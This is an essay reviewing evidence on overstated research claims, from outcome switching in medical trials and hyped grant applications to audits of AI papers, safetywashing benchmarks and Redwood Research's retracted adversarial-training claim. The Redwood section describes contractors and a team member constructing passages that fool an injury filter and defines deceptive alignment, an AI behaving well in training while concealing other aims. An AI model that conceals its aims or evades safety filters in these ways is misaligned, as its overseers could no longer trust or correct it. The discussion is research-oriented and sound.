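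The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave reporters a list of nine supposed errors in COMPare's coding of two trials. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all nine. They were judging their own work, but they published the documents, so others can check at least some of the answers. In one case, the editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was to be measured four weeks after treatment ended. The team accepted two other coding errors. In both, the authors had reported the outcome in the article's text under a different description.

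### The investigators' replies

Twenty teams of investigators replied to the 23 published letters. Goldacre and colleagues found that eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and that only one of the 58 trials, a trial of computerised therapy for depression called REEACT, received a correction to its outcomes. The REEACT investigators first replied that the only change they could see was having recruited more patients than planned, which they did not consider "a hanging offence". Less than a month later, they accepted that they should have been clearer about a change to the primary depression outcome.

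Some of the objections were fair. One team wrote that COMPare was also catching researchers who had "simply made minor errors of omission in their registry entries". COMPare had to rely on the registry for more than half of its trials, and a careless entry looks the same as a switched outcome. The investigators' own protocol may well be the better record in such cases, but readers without access to it can't use it to check whether outcomes were switched. Three teams wrongly concluded that they should have updated the registry, which would have hidden the discrepancy instead of explaining it.

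COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, and another team objected that this exaggerated the problem. That team had reported symptoms of depression and anxiety at several points over two years in the *BMJ*. COMPare counted 21 undeclared outcomes in the article, of the 25 it counted across all three *BMJ* trials. The rule is useful because investigators could otherwise pick the time point at which the treatment looks best. But it also means that one trial with many follow-up visits can have a large effect on a journal's average.

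The investigators of PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, replied that they had published their analysis plan before unblinding. If the plan settled every outcome, the results can't have influenced the choice. Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. They had also found three different sets of planned outcomes for the trial in two registries and a protocol. Both sides could be right, since an undeclared change can be harmless and still leave readers unable to tell whether it was.

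A team writing in *The Lancet* gave a weaker excuse. They said the word limit had prevented them from fully describing two of their three primary outcomes, but their article included 16 outcomes that weren't in the plan.

An experienced trialist commenting on the Retraction Watch interview asked whether the project would also have complained when Alexander Fleming reported the unexpected effect of penicillium mould on bacteria. The commenter had worked on one trial for seven years and thought it would be wrong to stop examining publicly funded data once the planned analyses were finished. Goldacre replied that investigators are welcome to report unexpected findings as long as they label them as such.

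### Why good faith is not enough

Several teams responded to criticism of their articles by defending their motives. The PATHWAY-2 investigators, for example, described themselves as academics with "no vested interests other than a wish to answer previously intractable questions". Goldacre and colleagues don't claim to know why investigators made so many inaccurate statements about the rules. They suggest that some may have misunderstood the rules and others may have been protecting their reputations. They also suggest a mixture of the two, in which researchers don't fully understand the rules and have little reason to learn them because they expect to face only one round of criticism.

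Readers don't need to know why an investigator dropped an outcome to judge how far to trust an article. An investigator who finds null results dull will drop the same outcomes as one who wants to hide them, and the article will exaggerate the treatment's benefits either way. An author's sincerity therefore does little to prevent selective reporting. Audits measure what authors report, so a high rate of discrepancies is not evidence of widespread dishonesty.

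### Checking before publication

Peer reviewers could catch switched outcomes while authors can still fix them, but many don't check the trial's registry entry. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial for a journal. Only a third had examined the entry, and most of the others said it was difficult or inconvenient to access. Among those who found discrepancies, 89% mentioned them in their review.

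An obvious remedy is to give reviewers the trial's registration details. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the PRE-REPORT study at 13 medical journals. All the journals began with their usual procedures and then switched, in random order, to sending reviewers a data sheet, which editors could also see. The sheet showed whether and when the investigators had registered the trial, and which primary outcomes they had registered when enrolment began. Reviewers didn't know they were in a study.

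The journals accepted 173 of the 419 manuscripts. In 40 of the 105 articles without the data sheet (38%) and 27 of the 68 with it (40%), the published primary outcome matched one the investigators had clearly registered in advance. After adjustment for differences between journals and over time, the estimated match rate was 6 percentage points lower with the sheet (90% confidence interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher). The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

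The test was also hard to pass. Jones and colleagues report that investigators had registered 49 of the accepted trials late and seven not at all. Reviewers can't fix that, so even perfect reviewing could have brought the rate to only 68%. The test measured whether outcomes matched, so persuading authors to disclose a change would apparently not have counted as a success.

In its feasibility study, *Discrepancy review* (2022), the TARG group assigned a team member to compare each manuscript with its registration and send the editor a list of changes for the authors to make. The aim was to get authors to disclose discrepancies, not to have their papers rejected. The group invited 18 journals. Five agreed to take part, and two sent a total of 21 manuscripts.

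Journals accepted 12 of the 21 manuscripts. The reviewers made 59 comments on those 12, and the authors fully addressed 31, partly addressed 10 and ignored 17. Three manuscripts accounted for 13 of the 17 ignored comments. For one of the three, the reason was probably a misunderstanding at the journal. The reviewers began with an 18-point checklist, which took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial registration. A version with eight questions took 28 minutes.

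These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so some authors might have made the same changes anyway. Only two of the 12 accepted papers were main reports of clinical trials, and both still had an undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome. In their reports, reviewers mostly agreed about which discrepancies were substantial. But when two reviewers separately rated how important it was to fix a manuscript's discrepancies, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.05).

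The TARG group recommended a randomised trial of discrepancy review. It calculated that 49 papers in each arm would be enough if the review cut the share of papers with a primary-outcome discrepancy from 33% to 10%. The 10% was a guess, and a trial would need many more papers to detect a smaller improvement.

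## Are claims about the wider benefits of research inflated too?

Academics have described in interviews how they exaggerate the future benefits of their work to win grants, and most medical discoveries that researchers called promising never became treatments. Neither finding shows how often researchers change the benefit they claim after seeing their results. The closest study compared British grant applications with later accounts of what the research had achieved. The two broadly agreed in about three quarters of cases, but the sample contained only successes.

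An auditor can check whether an article reports a trial's planned depression score, because the investigators had the score when they wrote the article. An impact claim is harder to check because it concerns effects outside the study, often years later, that depend on what other people do. If a biologist writes that a protein could be a target for cancer drugs, her data can't prove her wrong when the article appears. She probably hasn't set a deadline or defined success either, so people could still disagree 20 years later about whether she was right.

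### What academics say about their own promises

For years, UK research councils required applicants to state who outside academia might benefit from their project and how. The Australian Research Council asked for a shorter statement. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) interviewed 50 academics about these statements. According to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, the interviewees worked at two leading research universities, had written or reviewed impact statements, and came from across the arts and sciences.

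Many said that exaggeration was almost inevitable when a project had no obvious use, as in theoretical physics or literary theory. One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another didn't believe such claims but said they helped to get the money. An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to make them would get into trouble with their university.

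The UK councils let applicants explain why their project had no route to impact instead of claiming one, and said that the quality of the research mattered most. But interviewees who had assessed grants disagreed about whether impact was a deciding factor, so an applicant who doesn't know which view the reviewers will take has good reason to promise some impact.

Not everyone considered this dishonest. In *Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer quote an Australian lecturer who thought that describing how a project might fit into the bigger picture took imagination but was "not telling lies". They also quote Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, who said that only a few proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could tell which claims were plausible. Chubb and Watermeyer add that some headlines about their own study exaggerated its findings.

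The interviews are good evidence that some academics knowingly exaggerate and regard it as normal. They can't show how common this is, because they covered only 50 people at two universities and nobody compared the interviewees' statements with what happened later. Exaggerating in a proposal is more like spin in a trial abstract than like outcome switching, but it differs from both because the applicant makes the claim before the results exist. The proposal is also a dated record of the claim, so somebody could check it later.

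### Counting promotional words

Linguists have looked for exaggeration in far more documents by counting promotional words, which they call hype. Many of these documents come from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the UK government uses to decide how much research funding each university gets. In 2014 universities had to submit case studies of benefits their research had already brought, and they sent in 6,975.

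In *Hyping the REF*, Hyland and Jiang (2023) searched 800 of these case studies for about 400 promotional words and phrases, such as "novel", "unique" and "crucial". They read each instance in context, so they counted "a major achievement" but not "a major fungus". The case studies contained 2.11 promotional terms per 100 words, compared with 1.55 in a collection of research articles they had searched earlier with the same list. The rate was highest in chemistry (2.54) and physics (2.51) and lowest in social work and social policy (1.71). Hyland and Jiang suggest that authors use more promotion when the practical value of their work is less obvious, which fits what the interviewees said.

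Authors had a lot to gain from a high rating. Hyland and Jiang cite an estimate that a top-rated case study earned a university about £308,000. But counting words can't show whether the claims are true. The most common term was "new", which can be an accurate description of a method. Universities also chose their best examples, so some of the praise may have been deserved.

Promotional language has become more common in American grant applications too. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They identified 139 promotional adjectives whose frequency changed between 1985 and 2020, of which 130 became more common. The share of abstracts with at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% to 97%.

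In the same study, the 130 adjectives became more common by an average of 1,378%, but that average is dominated by words that were very rare in 1985, such as "sustainable", which appeared once that year. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the average as an increase of over 1,300% in the number of promotional words. The total roughly doubled, from about 6,000 promotional words per million in 1985 to 13,000 in 2020, according to *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024).

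Millar and colleagues studied only successful applications. Qiu and colleagues studied 11,535 applications, both funded and rejected, submitted to the NIH by applicants at one American university and to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. After they adjusted for applicants' track records and other factors, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 50% higher odds of funding. One percentage point is a large increase, since promotional words made up only about 1% of the average application. Before any adjustment, they made up 0.93% of funded NIH applications and 0.89% of rejected ones, a difference of two words in a 5,000-word proposal.

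Reviewers may be persuaded by the ideas in an application rather than by its promotional words. Peng and colleagues found that applicants used more of these words when their ideas were more unusual, judging by the combinations of earlier work they cited. Funded projects with more promotional language also led to articles in more highly cited journals. Some applicants may be enthusiastic because their ideas are better. But citations measure interest from other scientists, not whether anyone outside science benefited.

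In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell tested the effect of wording separately from that of the ideas by giving chiropractic students research abstracts with or without six added promotional phrases. The first 36 students rated the two versions about the same. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and students reading abstracts may not behave like reviewers choosing between grants.

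Researchers still face pressure to claim benefits after they win a grant. In *Dialling back 'impact' claims*, Bann, Courtin and colleagues (2024) argue that journals, funders and universities reward researchers for drawing policy conclusions from single studies, even though a single study can seldom support them.

### How often promises come true

Researchers have also tracked what became of medical promises. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, found 101 articles in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 containing a clear statement that a technology held promise for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had a positive one. Regulators had licensed five for clinical use, and doctors used only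 one of those extensively.

Most of the technologies, 74 of 101, never reached a published randomised trial. Of the 27 that did, 19 had at least one positive result. Technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom got one later. Human testing came about eight times as fast when the article had an author who worked in industry (confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may speed up testing because they can pay for it, or they may join projects that are already close to becoming products.

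In *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, Waters and Prasad (2021) made a similar check on cancer research. They searched for articles from 1999 to 2009 that contained "breakthrough", "landmark", "groundbreaking" or "highly promising", leaving out randomised trials. They then looked for resulting treatments that doctors had adopted by June 2020.

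| | Basic science articles, 1979–1983 | Cancer articles, 1999–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 101 | 88, making 70 distinct claims |
| Follow-up | About 20 years | Median of 15 years |
| Had a positive randomised trial | 19 (19%) | Not counted |
| Licensed or adopted | 5 (5%) | 12 of the 70 claims (17%) |
| Of those, the most successful | 1 in extensive use | 5 shown to lengthen survival, by a median of 2.8 months |

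The 17% figure is probably too high. Five of the 17 articles that Waters and Prasad counted as successes appeared less than a year before the treatment was approved, when its prospects were already fairly clear. One, on the drug imatinib, came out the same month as the approval. Without those five, 12 of 83 articles (14%) would have led to an adopted treatment.

Vague promises were also easier to fulfil. Some authors had described vaccines made from dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, as promising against cancer in general. Waters and Prasad counted these claims as successes because regulators approved one such treatment for prostate cancer. An author who had named breast cancer instead would presumably have been wrong. The same problem arises when researchers claim only that their work will "inform policy", because almost any later mention by an official could count.

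### Inflation or hard problems?

A success rate of 5% doesn't show that the authors exaggerated, because "promising" doesn't imply any particular probability. If they meant that each technology had a 5% chance of becoming a licensed treatment, they should have expected about five successes out of 101, which is what happened, but if they meant 50%, they were badly overconfident. We can't tell from the articles which they meant, and readers may have understood the word differently.

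Neither follow-up included a comparison group of articles that made no promises, so neither can show how informative the promises were. If one ordinary laboratory finding in a thousand led to a licensed treatment, the 5% success rate among findings called promising would be 50 times as high, and the label would be very informative despite being wrong 95% of the time. If ordinary findings also succeeded 5% of the time, the label would be worthless.

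Good ideas can also fail for reasons unrelated to the original claim, such as a rival treatment arriving first or no company wanting to pay for a trial. John Ioannidis, who co-wrote the study of the 101 articles, argues in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) that researchers' pursuit of significant results is partly to blame for claims that don't hold up, but that the greatest threat may come from projects with little scientific rationale and therefore little chance of success.

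Promised treatments can fail to arrive both because the problems are hard and because the promises were inflated. When few ideas succeed, even a carefully worded promise will usually fail, and an author who doesn't mention the low success rate gives readers too much hope. Readers should heavily discount a promise of a new treatment in either case, but they can't infer from the low success rate that its author was dishonest. To distinguish inflation from hard problems, someone has to record a probability and a deadline for many such promises in advance, then check how many come true.

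### A funder's dated predictions

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, keeps a record of this kind. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to their internal report. One prediction was that a grantee had a 70% chance of having staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. The predictions go into a database, and staff later score them as true or false.

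*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Javier Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by 16 March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had scored 743 as true or false, and 382 of these (51%) had come true.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were almost certain. Events they gave a probability above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. The events they considered least likely also happened somewhat more often than they predicted, 12% of the time compared with an average forecast of 6%.

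A reader of Open Philanthropy's forum post about the analysis argued that small errors in several ranges added up to evidence of overconfidence. Prieto agreed that this was a good point and ran further checks, which all suggested overconfidence, though not all strongly. Staff tended to make probabilities too extreme at both ends of the scale, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they were too optimistic about their grants.

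Calibration alone shows little about how much forecasters know, because someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen. The Brier score also measures how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

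Open Philanthropy's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a 70% chance would average 0.21, so the staff knew something, but not much, about which events would happen. They spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. Their accuracy didn't clearly fall for events further in the future, possibly because they avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. About half of the predictions looked two years ahead or less, and only 13% looked four years ahead or more.

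Prieto acknowledges biases in the record. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have picked easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without realising it. The 602 predictions that were ready to score but had no verdict may also differ from the rest. Staff had marked 115 as not assessed and had yet to score the other 487, often because they were waiting to see whether the grant would come up for renewal. Prieto also notes that he thought of all his hypotheses after looking at the data.

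A more basic limit is that most of the published examples concern milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire staff, whether an expert would rate its work highly, or whether the funder would want to renew the grant. In one example that came closer to a final benefit, the forecaster predicted that a group would help secure more than 20 new promises from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The forecaster expected these promises, if kept, to improve the lives of more than 20 million hens, but the prediction covered only the promises.

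An organisation can meet every milestone without helping anyone. According to the forum post, Open Philanthropy makes predictions partly because the impact of its grants is hard to measure. Staff may never learn whether a grant caused a success, but they can check whether their predictions came true. The record shows that a funder can keep dated predictions for thousands of events, but not how accurate people are about final benefits. Nor does it show how much applicants exaggerate, since the forecasters were the funder's own staff and were not pitching for money.

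### Comparing the first claim with the later one

The UK system allowed a more direct comparison because some projects had both an impact statement in the grant application and a REF case study written years later. In *How unpredictable is research impact?*, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023) traced case studies back to the grants behind them and found 2,194 matching pairs. For 209 of these pairs, they could compare the benefit researchers had predicted with the one their university later claimed, and the two were aligned in 76% of the 209.

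Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?* reports that topics matched at least partly in 84% of pairs, and the intended beneficiaries matched in 88%. An exact topic match meant that the same technology or research output appeared in both documents. In 54% of pairs, researchers had worked with the intended users, which may have helped keep projects to their original plans.

This result and the interviews, in which academics described their impact statements as made-up stories, could both be accurate, because the comparison of 209 pairs left out projects that achieved nothing. Universities submitted case studies only for research that had brought some benefit, and they chose the ones they expected to score well. In an earlier version of their article, Yaqub and colleagues also warned that the REF might favour predicted benefits over unexpected ones, which would raise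 the rate of agreement further.

The sample also leans towards recent, shorter projects. *Data summary*, a set of unsigned working notes that appears to describe the same data, counts impact statements for only 188 of 1,656 grants. Its author regretted losing the longer projects, whose benefits might have differed more from those planned.

The 24% of pairs that didn't align aren't necessarily cases of impact rationalization, because a REF case study can describe a benefit the research achieved without presenting it as the reason for the project.

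The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks applicants to describe their project's "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. *From intent to impact* compared the public abstracts of NSF projects with the reports that researchers wrote at the end. The abstracts proposed significantly more impacts than the reports recorded, across nearly all the types examined. This evidence shows more about the number of benefits reported than about whether researchers replaced the proposed benefits with different ones. The study does not conclude that scientists were being disingenuous.

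Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, found that researchers tended to underreport their broader-impact activities. *Broader impacts in NSF's Division of Environmental Biology leave hope for improvement* (2015), a summary of their study of 596 proposals, reports that researchers proposed more than twice as many activities for under-represented groups as they later recorded. They may have dropped the missing activities or carried them out without reporting them, and many reports gave too little detail to tell which. Watts and colleagues also note that the NSF's confidentiality rules have made it hard for outsiders to compare proposals with outcomes.

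No published study seems to have compared, step by step, the impact routes that researchers claimed before and after their results. Yaqub and colleagues compared topics and beneficiaries, which can stay the same even if the steps between them change. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether researchers are more likely to change their impact claims after a disappointing result, or measured how often they disclose the change. Auditors of clinical trials ask these questions about outcomes.

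The British comparison will be harder to repeat because in 2020 UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils, dropped the separate impact sections from its application forms. According to *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, 2020), an internal memo said that the requirement had helped to change research culture, but that in most cases the information had not led to better funding decisions. Applicants can still describe the expected benefits elsewhere in the proposal, but auditors will have to look for them.

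## What has been measured in AI research?

Two audits from 2026 suggest that AI papers often claim more than their evidence supports. In each, about half of the claims or conclusions went too far, at least on one reading of the wording. Both audits covered technical claims, such as what a component inside a model does or what a test of one chatbot shows about AI in general. They didn't compare the benefits researchers expected from a project with the benefits they claimed once they had results. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison for AI safety research. There are individual cases and testimony from people in the field, but these can't show how often impact claims are overstated.

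### Claims about models' inner workings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. This includes its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and its layers, the stages of that computation. Researchers often write that a component "encodes" a concept, or that they have found "the circuit" for a task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether the evidence behind such claims is as strong as the wording. They used computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step scale of causal evidence, which they illustrate with a model refusing harmful requests.

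| Step | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer produces refusal |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it also works on new kinds of prompt |
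| 3. Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would different activations have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in that case | The same is true of other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues gave two scores to each of 186 claims from 50 papers, one for the step the method reaches and one for the step the wording implies. If researchers train a probe to predict refusal from a layer's activations, their method reaches step 1. If they then write that the model "encodes" refusal, the wording implies step 3, and the claim has a gap of two steps.

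Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a confidence interval of 44% to 63%. The gap was one step for 76 claims and two steps for 23. Typically, researchers had altered some components, seen the model's behaviour change, and called those components "the circuit", although other components might do the same job. About 53% of claims had a gap both in abstracts and in the rest of the paper, whereas in the medical trials that Boutron and colleagues audited, spin was more common in abstracts. This suggests that interpretability researchers write this way out of habit rather than because an abstract leaves no room for qualifications.

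The 53.5% figure depends heavily on the coder. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding under human supervision. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, score the same claims again from fixed instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims, nearly 12 percentage points below its original result.

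They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two coders. Their target, set in advance, was more than 0.6 on both scores. The models reached 0.66 on the method but 0.56 on the wording. All seven models agreed about whether a claim had a gap in just under half of cases. Even good agreement would be weak evidence that the scores were right, because the models learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

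Humans checked only part of this work. They defined the steps and reviewed the scoring of about 25 claims used as worked examples. They also set up a check of 43 claims, from 12 papers, against the original texts. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. This suggests that the model mostly copied the claims accurately, but it is weaker evidence about whether readers would interpret "encodes" as a causal claim.

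Joshi and colleagues don't seem to have settled what "encodes" claims themselves. Their coding rules put it on step 3, but the checklist they offer to authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which is step 1. If "encodes" belongs on step 1, a probe would be enough to support the claim, and many of the two-step gaps would disappear. They did try a milder change, forgiving the 12 claims whose gap rested only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, which lowered the rate to 47%. They conclude that between 47% and 54% of claims use wording that is too strong, but the disagreement between models suggests a much wider range.

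They read the gaps charitably because they think the field has no settled vocabulary for causal evidence, and many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can find the information. They ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One of their worked examples supports them. The paper described an algorithm inside a model as fully reverse-engineered, which was more than its methods strictly established, but several other groups have replicated the findings. The pilot therefore estimates how many claims a hurried reader could take too strongly, not how many are false.

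### Unstated assumptions

An experiment that intervenes on a model can still fail to establish what causes its behaviour. In activation patching, researchers replace some of a model's activations with others and see whether its answer changes. If it does, they may conclude that the part they patched normally produces the behaviour. But the answer would also change if the patch activated a parallel pathway that is usually inactive, so the conclusion depends on assuming that this did not happen.

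Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten interpretability papers, several of them influential, stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section listing them, six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. In five of the papers, the researchers offered a good score on some test as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. In another three, they did so with caveats. The other two, both written to criticise such tests, clearly separated the score from the assumptions.

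The missing assumptions can be wrong. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activity into separate features, which they often treat as the basic units of the model's computation. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study that compared a larger autoencoder with a smaller one trained on the same data. About a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one, which is hard to explain if both had found the model's real units.

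Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so the results can't show how common the omission is, and only one person coded them. They also judged the papers against a format borrowed from economics that nobody had asked interpretability researchers to follow. To test their findings, they had two people code 30 papers using only the abstracts and basic details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 contained a section on assumptions, but this adds little because an abstract seldom shows what sections a paper has.

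The coders also often disagreed. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers relied on a test score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.43 for that question and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that the abstracts contained too little information to apply them.

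### Conclusions about "AI" from tests of particular models

Researchers can also overstate how widely a result applies. Suppose doctors give an old, free chatbot some case histories, find that it often misses the diagnosis, and conclude that AI can't diagnose patients. That conclusion may be accurate for the chatbot they tested but wrong for the best models available.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical tasks. About a third were in medicine, and the rest were in law, programming, education, science and other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested (interval 47% to 58%). A language model classified the papers, and the researchers corrected for its errors by comparing its answers with their own for 231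 papers, using another language model to settle their disagreements. In that set, the share was 53.2%. General conclusions have also become more common, with the odds rising by about 23% a year.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how outdated the tested models were, using an index of model ability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available when the tests were run. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. But most papers don't include test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose newer models, but the difference shows how much the larger figure depends on the 180-day assumption.

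If researchers picked weak models to show that AI fails, we would expect papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than other papers. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted a larger gap in these papers but did not find one. The gap was an estimated 0.29 points smaller, with an interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger.

A broad conclusion may still be true. If one model can pass an exam, later ones probably can too, and some weaknesses persist across models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, and they write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They don't accuse individual researchers of bad faith. Their audit covers practical uses of AI, so it can't show how often AI safety researchers generalise too far.

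### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure anything separate from general ability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. The statistical method they used finds the combination of test scores that varies most between models, and this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means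 that the more capable model always scores as safer on that benchmark, and −1 means that it always scores as less safe.

| Benchmark or measure | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Whether a model's answers suit human preferences | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 0.62 |
| ANLI | Resistance to questions written to fool older models | 0.82 |
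| Brier score | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.96 |
| Calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Biosecurity questions | Lack of knowledge that could help to make biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench and ANLI were therefore at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. The benchmarks for jailbreaks and weapons knowledge were well below that threshold, and more capable models tended to do worse on them.

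Whether calibration appears to improve can depend on which of the two measures is used. Open Philanthropy used the Brier score to judge its forecasts, and it is a reasonable way to compare methods on a single model. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more capable model will usually score better even if it is no better calibrated. A team that compared an old model with a new one could report a large improvement in calibration with the Brier score and perhaps none with the calibration error, though both numbers would be accurate.

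However, Ren and colleagues measured benchmarks, not what researchers said about them. They showed that safetywashing would be easy, but did not count how many papers had done it. They suggest three causes but offer no data for them. People may assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies may want to look responsible, and researchers may describe their work as safety to please grantmakers. The last cause fits what academics told Chubb and Watermeyer about grant applications.

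A technique can also be useful despite a strong correlation across models. If researchers raise the score while holding the model fixed, greater scale can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues reply that rules requiring this have been weak in practice, because later researchers tend to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The idea was still in use in 2026, when Gringras and Salahshoor named the study as the closest in method to their own and described its subject as inflated claims about safety. That description is slightly too generous, because the study didn't compare papers' claims with their results, as an audit of claims would have to.

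### Redwood Research's correction

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an impact claim in 2022 and partly withdrew it later that year. The team had tried to build a filter that would catch any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. The injuries stood in for catastrophes that a future AI system might cause. Contractors searched for passages that the filter missed, and the team trained the filter on them, a method called adversarial training. In its first account, the team wrote that this work was progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while concealing other aims.

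The results in that account were modest. In ordinary use, an estimated 0.003% of the continuations that passed the filter contained an injury before adversarial training and 0.002% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Contractors using software to help them needed 13 minutes to find a passage that fooled the filter before the training and 26 minutes afterwards. A reader who had hoped that fooling the filter would become many times harder asked in the comments whether the project had worked at all.

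In its second account, the team said it had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and had fallen well short. After the results came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of involving an injury. The team wrote that the tone of the first account had been too positive, said it regretted the misleading impression, and added a notice to the original.

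By the definitions used for clinical trials, this was spin, not outcome switching. The team had reported the disappointing numbers from the start and had described the project publicly before it had results. It had also disclosed in a footnote that it dropped a planned second stage. It corrected only its description of how much the work had achieved. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, although the result gave little support to that route to impact. That may have been reasonable, because the team thought its own training choices could explain the failure.

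In this case, an AI safety group overstated a result and then voluntarily said so. We can't tell from it how often other groups overstate results, because those that don't correct themselves leave no such record.

### Ngo's charge

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that many safety researchers helped speed up AI development while telling themselves and others that they were making it safer. He thinks it is easy to rationalize a project's marginal impact (the difference that one project makes) because the future could unfold in so many ways. A researcher who wants to do a project for its prestige can nearly always imagine a future in which it helps.

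One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that let a language model browse the web. He remembers a colleague presenting it as safety work, roughly because models that can look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety joined the project. According to Ngo, ChatGPT grew directly out of WebGPT, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI development.

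Another example is the "overhang" argument that it can be safer to speed up AI progress now. If developers hold back, easy improvements pile up, and somebody may later make them all at once, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whichever part of AI progress they were working on and assumed that some other bottleneck would limit the overall pace. If researchers speed up algorithms, investment and public interest for the same reason, few bottlenecks remain.

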